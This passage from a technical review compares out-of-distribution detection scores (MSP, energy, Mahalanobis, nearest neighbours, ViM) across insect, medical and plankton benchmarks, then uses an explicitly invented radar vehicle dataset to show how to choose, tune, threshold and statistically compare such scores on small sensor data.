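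Another change in training, which used no outliers, was to replace the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, so that the class probabilities no longer had to sum to one. This raised the AUROC on flowers to 79.4%, almost as high as with the distance.

In the largest and oldest of these studies, *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification*, Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on two million photographs of 142 insect species. They compared the MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score. This selection was reasonable at the time, but it leaves out nearest neighbours, ReAct and ViM.

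The energy score did best on all four unknown sets: human faces, ImageNet objects, other living things and other insects. It also almost always did best across 45 classifiers of three designs, with accuracies from 80% to 97.5%. Even with the best network, however, its AUROC was only 72%, and the chosen threshold accepted 69% of known images and 31% of unknown ones.

Saadati and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis distance was sensitive to class imbalance. Its performance changed when they fitted it to three different sets of 58,362 images, one with 411 images per species and two with uneven numbers. The energy score and the MSP were stable, but neither needs fitting and the classifier stayed the same, so their stability is not evidence that they would work well with a classifier trained on very uneven classes.

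### Do feature-based scores win on specialised imagery?

Gutbrod and colleagues found that, on medical data, scores computed from features consistently beat those computed only from logits or probabilities. The table lists their three benchmarks alongside the other studies. The last column covers only the energy score, the MSP, ReAct, the single-layer Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM. For studies that report near unknowns separately, it uses those results.

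| Data | Known classes | Images per class | Network and pretraining | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (OASIS-3) | 2 | 288 and 944 | R(2+1)D, on video clips | ViM |
| Tumour cells (MIDOG) | 3 | 451 to 1,153 | ResNet-50, on ImageNet | Mahalanobis distance, just ahead of ViM |
| Apple leaves | 5 | 1,184 to 4,826 | ResNet-18, on ImageNet | Nearest neighbours (flowers only) |
| Surgical instruments (PhaKIR) | 7 | 125 to 1,891 | ResNet-18, on ImageNet | ViM |
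| Plankton | 54 | Described only as abundant | Nine networks, no pretraining | ViM |
| Insects | 142 | About 14,000 on average, very uneven | RegNetY (best of three), on Instagram photographs | Energy score |

A distance score or ViM ranks first in five of the six rows, but ViM includes the energy score, so its wins only partly support the claim. The plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses no logits, ranks below the energy score on near plankton and on insects.

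The number of classes may matter. The Mahalanobis distance beat the energy score by 6 to 47 points on the medical benchmarks, which have two to seven classes, and lost to it on the two datasets with 54 and 142 classes. But it did not always lead when there were few classes. It was 3 points behind the energy score on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, in OpenOOD's near test, and level with it on MIDOG, which has three, when only the tumour changed.

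Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images also vary less in brightness than photographs, which could make the features more compact. The average standard deviation of pixel intensity is 0.148 for MIDOG, 0.149 for PhaKIR and 0.226 for ImageNet. But the Mahalanobis distance led the energy score by 6 points on MIDOG and 36 on PhaKIR, so pixel variation cannot explain the size of the lead.

The source of the unknown images seems to explain more. Distance scores led by the most when the unknown images came from another scanner, another kind of operation or another photograph collection. When the known and unknown images shared a source, as in the near plankton test and two of the MIDOG sets, the energy score did about as well. The insect study and ImageNet show that a new source does not always favour the Mahalanobis distance, at least with many classes. This explanation is tentative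 because no study varied the source and the number of classes separately.

### What could carry over to radar

The brain scans are the most similar to radar data because they are grey, have two classes and include only a few hundred examples of the smaller class. The distances worked well on them despite the lack of colour. But Gutbrod and colleagues had brought all the scans to the same resolution and removed the skull, so a scan from another source could stand out more than an out-of-distribution radar image would among images taken over varied ground.

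If distances mainly detect a change of source, they should flag radar images from a new sensor or an unusual viewing angle well. Their advantage should shrink when an unknown vehicle appears in the same scene as the known ones. They would also flag known vehicles seen by the new sensor, as the nearest-neighbour distance did in Rainey and colleagues' radar tests.

The confident mislabelling as "grasper" could also happen with radar images, because the failure comes from how the classifier divides its feature space and can occur without colour. A network that has learned one loosely defined vehicle class might assign most unknown vehicles to it with high confidence. In the ship tests, the MSP likewise gave many unknown ships higher confidence than known ones.

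ViM's results partly answer the earlier question of how to set D, the size of its principal subspace, when there are few classes. *OpenMIBOOD* tried six values and selected the largest, D = 256, on all three medical benchmarks. But ViM was never the best score in Lee and Kim's tests on MSTAR, so its success on medical images and plankton is not enough reason to prefer it for vehicles.

Other findings probably depend on colour or fine detail that radar images lack. Flowers differ from leaves in colour, and a network pretrained on photographs is likely to represent that difference well. Changes in tissue stain are also partly changes in colour, which may have helped the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance on MIDOG. Telling plankton from bubbles depends on fine structure, and a radar image with foot-sized pixels would not show such structure on a vehicle. The high AUROCs in these tests are therefore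 a poor guide to the AUROC a radar detector could reach, even if the scores ranked in a similar order.

A newer pathology method needs only one example slide per class. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model pretrained on tissue images and text. For each known class, it averages the model's vectors for a written description and the example slide. A new slide's score is the highest cosine similarity between its vector and any of these averages.

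In tests on more than 14,700 slides, this method beat 40 existing detectors. The comparison may favour it, because Kahya and colleagues ran the existing detectors on a ResNet-18 that received each slide's list of features as if it were a one-pixel-high image. Using the method on radar would require a model that links radar images to text well enough to describe each vehicle.

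## Choosing and testing a score on a small sensor dataset

A user cannot tell from published rankings which score will work best on a new radar or sonar dataset, because the order changes with the network and with the class held out. *No True State-of-the-Art?* warns that a method may also do worse when the training set is smaller. The user therefore has to compare the scores on the new dataset itself.

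An invented radar dataset, with invented results, can show how to choose and test a score. It has 60 images of each of five vehicle types (tank, truck, howitzer, personnel carrier and bulldozer). The images come from six collection runs, on different days and at different sites, with ten images of each type per run.

### Holding out each class in turn

1. Keep the runs apart. Runs 1 to 4 are for training, run 5 for setting the threshold and run 6 for the final test.
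2. Leave out one vehicle type and train a classifier on the other four. This gives 160 training images, 40 known images for the threshold and 40 for the test.
3. Save the feature h and the logits of every image, so that all the scores come from the same network.
4. Compute the MSP, the energy score, ReAct with the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage, and the nearest-neighbour distance.
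5. Measure the AUROC between the 40 known images in run 6 and the ten images of the held-out type from the same run.
6. Repeat with each of the other types held out, and repeat everything with five random training seeds.

The held-out type also has 40 images in runs 1 to 4, but the network was trained on images of other vehicles with the same ground and lighting geometry. For that reason alone, the held-out images could score as more familiar than the known images in run 6, as the smoky frames did in the surgical videos. To use them fairly, the user can rotate the runs so that each serves once as the test run, which takes six times as much training.

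The table gives the AUROC for each held-out type, in per cent, averaged over the five seeds.

| Held-out type | MSP | Energy score | ReAct | Mahalanobis, shrunk | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 71 | 73 | 73 | 85 | 82 |
| Truck | 80 | 82 | 83 | 93 | 88 |
| Howitzer | 74 | 75 | 74 | 88 | 84 |
| Personnel carrier | 68 | 67 | 69 | 58 | 74 |
| Bulldozer | 82 | 83 | 81 | 96 | 87 |
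| Mean | 75 | 76 | 76 | 84 | 83 |
| Worst | 68 | 67 | 69 | 58 | 74 |

The Mahalanobis distance has the best mean by one point, but it performs close to chance when the unknown is a personnel carrier. The nearest-neighbour distance is the safer choice because the user doesn't know which kind of vehicle will turn up. If only bulldozers had been held out, the Mahalanobis distance would have looked like the better choice. Awais and colleagues warn that conclusions from a single held-out class are incomplete, and recommend testing several.

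Comparing seeds shows how much the AUROC depends on the training run. Suppose the five AUROCs for personnel carriers are 70, 78, 73, 77 and 72 with nearest neighbours, and 55, 61, 58, 60 and 56 with the Mahalanobis distance. Each method's AUROC varies by six to eight points across seeds, but nearest neighbours is always 15 to 17 points higher, so the choice of seed does not explain the gap. However, every seed uses the same test images, so more seeds cannot correct for an unrepresentative test set.

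It also helps to compute the AUROC a second time using only the known images that the network classifies correctly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, so that flagging ordinary classification errors doesn't improve a score's AUROC. An operator may want those errors flagged, but flagging them doesn't show that the score detects unknown vehicles.

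### Choosing the settings without the final unknowns

The MSP and the energy score at T = 1 have nothing to tune. The other scores require choosing a parameter: the clipping level c for ReAct, k for the nearest-neighbour distance, and the amount of shrinkage for the Mahalanobis distance. If k is chosen because it works best on trucks, the result on trucks is too optimistic, because the operator will not have images of the next unknown vehicle to tune on.

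*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* avoids this, as OpenOOD does, by tuning on separate unknown classes. It also sets aside 1,000 known images for tuning on the CIFAR datasets, more than three times the size of the whole invented dataset. A small dataset has no spare classes, but a nested design can reuse the ones it has. With trucks as the final unknowns, it works as follows:

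1. Remove every truck image.
2. Hold out one of the other four types, train on the remaining three using runs 1 to 3, and try each setting on run 4.
3. Repeat this with each of the four types held out, and keep the setting with the best average AUROC.
4. Train on all four types using runs 1 to 4, and test on run 6 with trucks as the unknowns.

The next table shows this for k. The last column gives the result on trucks, which the user must not look at when choosing.

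| k | Tank | Howitzer | Personnel carrier | Bulldozer | Mean | Final test on trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 80 | 70 | 84 | 78 | 85 |
| 3 | 81 | 83 | 73 | 87 | 81 | 88 |
| 10 | 80 | 79 | 66 | 87 | 78 | 91 |

The nested design selects k = 3 and gives 88%. Tuning on the trucks would have selected k = 10 and given 91%, although k = 10 does worse on average with the other types.

A network trained without trucks and tanks can help choose the settings for both the truck test and the tank test, so choosing settings requires only ten networks, one for each pair of types. The final tests need five more networks, and deployment needs one trained on all five types. That makes 16 networks per seed, or 80 for five seeds. The deployed classifier can use the setting with the best average over all the pairs.

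Each inner test has only 30 known and 10 unknown images, so a fine search would mostly fit noise. Three or four values per setting are enough. The clipping level should be a percentile rather than an absolute number, because activations differ in size between networks. The Ledoit–Wolf formula sets the shrinkage without any search.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on photographs. They left out random groups of classes, retrained the network each time, and chose the settings with the best average AUROC. They then used those settings on the network trained on all the classes. For ReAct and nearest neighbours, the near and far averages on four benchmarks were at most 1.7 points below those from tuning on OpenOOD's supplied unknowns. For a shaping function with seven settings, the gap reached 3.4 points.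 Held-out classes therefore seem good enough for choosing a single setting, but less reliable when there are seven to choose.

Their results also show that tuning on artificial noise is risky. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with iNaturalist as the unknown set, the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 63.8% when they tuned k on noise and 86.0% when they tuned it on held-out classes. For the same network, ReAct did slightly better on four of the five unknown sets when tuned on noise than on held-out classes, but a user cannot tell in advance which will work better.

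Mondal and colleagues sampled their known images from the networks' training images, which is safer with thousands of images than with 30 per class. They also had at least ten classes. With only five, holding out two at a time removes 40% of them, so the inner networks may differ more from the final one.

### How precise is the threshold?

The threshold should be set using only images of known targets. Lee and Kim point out that a threshold tuned on a few unknown targets becomes less accurate as other unknown targets appear.

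In the truck test, run 5 supplies 40 known images. Their scores divide the range into 41 intervals, and a new known image's score is equally likely to fall into each. If the user sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the 40 scores and rejects anything lower, two of the intervals lie below the threshold, so on average 2/41 of new known images, or 4.9%, are rejected.

This is an average over many possible sets of 40 images, and the user has only one. The share rejected varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 39, whose standard deviation is 3.3 percentage points. The threshold has about an 8% chance of rejecting more than 10% of new known images, and a 6% chance of rejecting less than 1%. With 200 images and the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, the average is almost the same, at 5.0%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.5 percentage points.

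Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They criticise earlier guarantees for controlling false rejections only on average over calibration sets (the known images used to set the threshold). Their own guarantee holds with high probability for the user's particular calibration set, but that set must be large. Their experiments use 5,000 images.

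The calculation assumes that the 40 images are independent and that new images come from the same source. Ten images of one truck from one run are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The calculation also does not apply to images from a new site or viewing angle.

The FPR95, the share of unknowns accepted, also has sampling error from the limited number of unknown images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark of photographs, gives its standard error for a fixed threshold as at most 1/(2√n), where n is the number of unknown images. This bound is 2 percentage points for the benchmark's 655 images, 8 for 40 images and 16 for ten. Error in the threshold adds to this. An FPR95 from ten images can therefore show that a score fails completely, but it cannot rank two reasonable scores.

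### How precise is the AUROC?

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC A measured on n known and m unknown images:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.85 and 40 images of each kind, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and the standard error is 0.044, or 4.4 points. With only the ten unknown images from run 6, it rises to between 5.7 and 8.0 points, depending on which group the formula treats as positive.

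If two scores had AUROCs of 85% and 88% on separate sets of 40 known and 40 unknown images, and each AUROC had a standard error of about 4.4 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points, so the 3-point lead could easily be noise.

Comparing the scores on the same images is more precise, because an unusually hard image tends to lower both AUROCs. The table shows how the range of plausible differences shrinks as the two AUROCs' errors become more correlated, assuming each AUROC has a standard error of 4.4 points.

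| Correlation of the errors | Standard error of the difference | Approximate 95% range for a lead of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate images) | 6.2 | −9 to 15 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | −2 to 8 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 5.7 |

The user does not need to know the correlation, because paired resampling accounts for it:

1. Draw 40 known and 40 unknown images at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some images appear twice and others not at all.
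2. Compute the AUROC of both scores on exactly these images, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Discard the lowest 50 and the highest 50. The rest span an approximate 95% range.

If the range includes zero, the user should treat the two scores as tied and prefer the one that performs better on its worst class or has fewer settings. With several seeds, the user should average the difference over the seeds in step 2 before recording it.

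Resampling should draw images from neighbouring angles together, as a block. Drawing them one by one counts near-copies as separate evidence and makes the range too narrow. Resampling a single test run also cannot show how much the results would change on another run.

Picking the score with the highest test AUROC tends to overstate its performance. If five scores were equally good and their errors were independent, with a standard error of 4.4 points each, the highest AUROC would be about 5 points too high on average. Scores tested on the same images have correlated errors, so the bias is smaller, but the highest AUROC still tends to be too high. To remove this bias, the user can choose both the score and its settings in the inner tests, and use the final test only to evaluate that choice.

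### Signs that the test is misleading

According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, MSTAR covers the full circle around each vehicle at one-degree intervals. If a user put a random fifth of such images in the test set, about 96% of the test images would have at least one near-duplicate, taken one degree away, in the training set. The nearest-neighbour distance would then appear to work extremely well on known vehicles, but the test would not show whether it works on them from new angles.

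Comparing a random split with a split by run shows whether near-duplicates in the training and test sets are making a threshold look better than it is. If the threshold rejects 5% of known images under the random split and 25% under the split by run, the 5% is mostly due to near-duplicates. The usual MSTAR split only partly fixes this. It trains on images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) of 17 degrees and tests on images taken at 15 degrees.

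Splitting by run also doesn't help if all 60 truck images show the same truck. MSTAR can be used to test for this because it includes three BMP2s and three T72s, each with its own serial number. The user can train on one vehicle of a type and count how many images of the other two the detector rejects.

**Background.** As Shaya's test showed, the ground alone can often identify an MSTAR vehicle. To check whether a score depends on the ground, the user can blank out the vehicle in every test image, known and unknown, and compute the AUROC again. It should fall towards 50%. If it stays at 80%, the score can separate known from unknown images by the ground alone. The blank patch is unfamiliar to the network, but both groups have it. A tight crop around the vehicle reduces the problem, although some background usually remains.

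**Brightness.** An image's average pixel value can serve as a sixth score. If it separates trucks from known vehicles almost as well as the detector does, the detector may be responding mainly to brightness. This isn't always an error, because some vehicles reflect more strongly than others. The user can rescale all the images to the same average brightness, retrain the network, and see how much the AUROC drops.

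MSTAR allows a test under new conditions because it includes images of three vehicles (the 2S1, the BRDM2 and the ZSU23) at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees. There are 863 images at 30 degrees, so the standard error of the share rejected is at most 1.7 percentage points. If a threshold rejects 5% of these vehicles at 15 degrees and 60% at 30 degrees, the change in angle causes most of the rejections at 30 degrees. The user can then collect training images at 30 degrees or switch the detector off at that angle, since the viewing angle is known. A separate threshold for each angle would restore the acceptance rate, but it might also accept most unknown vehicles.

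The same check applies to a new site or sensor. Awais and colleagues recommend testing transfer between two datasets in both directions, because the failures differ by direction. Results for a rare class can also be unstable. On OpenSARShip, their average precision for unknown fishing vessels was 23.5%, with a spread of 7.4 points over repeated runs.

### Combining two scores

Combining a logit-based score with a feature-based score can help only if the two miss different unknowns. The user can check this by listing the unknown images that each score accepts. In the invented results, the Mahalanobis distance does well on four types but poorly on personnel carriers, where the energy score is nine points better.

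The two scores need a common scale, because an energy score might range from 3 to 12 and a Mahalanobis score from −200 to −40. One option is to subtract each score's mean on known images and divide by its standard deviation on those images. If known images have a mean energy score of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, an image that scores 5 gets −2.

The other option is a p-value, the share of known images that score as low as the new one. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) defines it for scores that are higher for familiar images. With n calibration images, the usual estimate is

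p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below S(x)) / (n + 1)

With 40 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/41, or 2.4%. All images that score below the lowest calibration score get this p-value, so p-values cannot rank the most unusual images, whereas standardised scores can.

Taking the lower of two standardised scores can detect unknown images that adding the scores would miss. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which an unknown image raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum does not change. Scores of 0.5 and −2.5 have the same sum as scores of −1 and −1, but the lower values are −2.5 and −1. The sum works better when an unknown image lowers both scores slightly.

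Fisher's method combines p-values by multiplying them, and it assumes they are independent. *CODiT* (2022) gives the general formula, which for two p-values with product t reduces to t(1 − log t). Two p-values of 10% combine to 5.6%, which looks like stronger evidence. However, scores from one network on one image are rarely independent. If the two scores always agreed, the second would add no evidence and the correct combined value would still be 10%.

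Combining two scores can also make the detector reject more known images. Suppose each score has its own threshold, set at the second-lowest of 40 calibration scores, and the detector rejects an image if either score falls below its threshold. The average share of known images rejected is 4.9% if the same images always fall below both thresholds, 9.5% if the scores are independent, and at most 9.8%.

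A Bonferroni correction for two scores halves the limit for each. With 40 calibration images and an overall limit of 5%, each threshold has to be the lowest calibration score. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter rule that allows for any dependence between the scores and for a limited calibration set. For two scores, a 5% limit and a safety margin that they call conservative, it rejects an image only if one p-value is at most 0.83% or both are at most 1.67%. No p-value can be as low as 1.67% with fewer than 59 calibration images, so with 40 the detector would never reject an image.

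A simpler method suits small datasets better. The user computes the combined score for each of the 40 calibration images and sets one threshold at the second-lowest value. This again rejects 4.9% of new known images on average, regardless of how the two scores depend on each other. The means and standard deviations should come from other known images, or the 4.9% is only approximate. However, each score must be lower to reject an image than it would if used alone, so the combination can miss an unknown that one score alone would have caught.

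The evidence for combining scores comes mainly from tests on photographs. The table shows the percentage of unknown images that Magesh and colleagues detected when CIFAR-10 was the known set and 10% of known images were rejected. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network and unknowns | Energy score | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Mahalanobis, several layers | Several layers and energy |
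|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, house numbers | 73.2 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-34, LSUN | 81.2 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 42.4 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 96.9 | 84.1 | 96.4 | 98.2 |

On the DenseNet, the better single score depends on the unknowns, while the combination does well in both cases. Adding the energy score to the distances gains between −0.2 and 4.0 points. All these unknowns are far from CIFAR-10, so the results do not show how well a combination would detect an unknown tank. On a small dataset, the user should include the combination as one more candidate in the inner tests and keep it only if it improves the result for the worst class.

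### Which score to try first

The conditions in the next table can overlap, and the suggestions are starting points for the held-out-class test.

| Observed condition | First score to try | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three known classes | A distance to the class means, with the MSP as baseline | The logits ignore most feature directions, and with two classes the energy score often ranks images as the MSP does | Moderate: the logic is firm, but the distance won only four of six ship tests |
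| Fewer training images than features | Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage | It uses all the images to estimate the spread | Moderate for shrinkage, from text; weak for its lead over nearest neighbours, from one group of MSTAR vehicles |
| One known class varies much more than the others | Nearest neighbours with a small k | It has no shared covariance for that class to inflate | Weak: a possible explanation of Lee and Kim's results that nobody has tested |
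| A hundred or more classes and no negative features | ReAct or SCALE | Both reduce the advantage of features with a few large spikes | Strong for some convolutional networks on photographs; almost none on radar or sonar |
| Features that can be negative, as in many transformers | ViM or the MSP, not ASH or SCALE | Pruning and rescaling assume that small activations mean little | Strong on photographs |
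| Unknown vehicles in the same scenes as known ones | Energy score and nearest neighbours, side by side | Distances lose much of their lead when the source does not change | Moderate on medical and plankton images; untested on radar |
| Unknowns mainly from a new sensor or site | Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours | Distances respond to changes in how the images were made | Moderate on medical images, but they also reject known targets |
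| The best score changes with the held-out class | The lower of a standardised energy score and a standardised distance | Each can catch unknowns that the other misses | Moderate on photographs, from Magesh and colleagues' related method; untested on radar |
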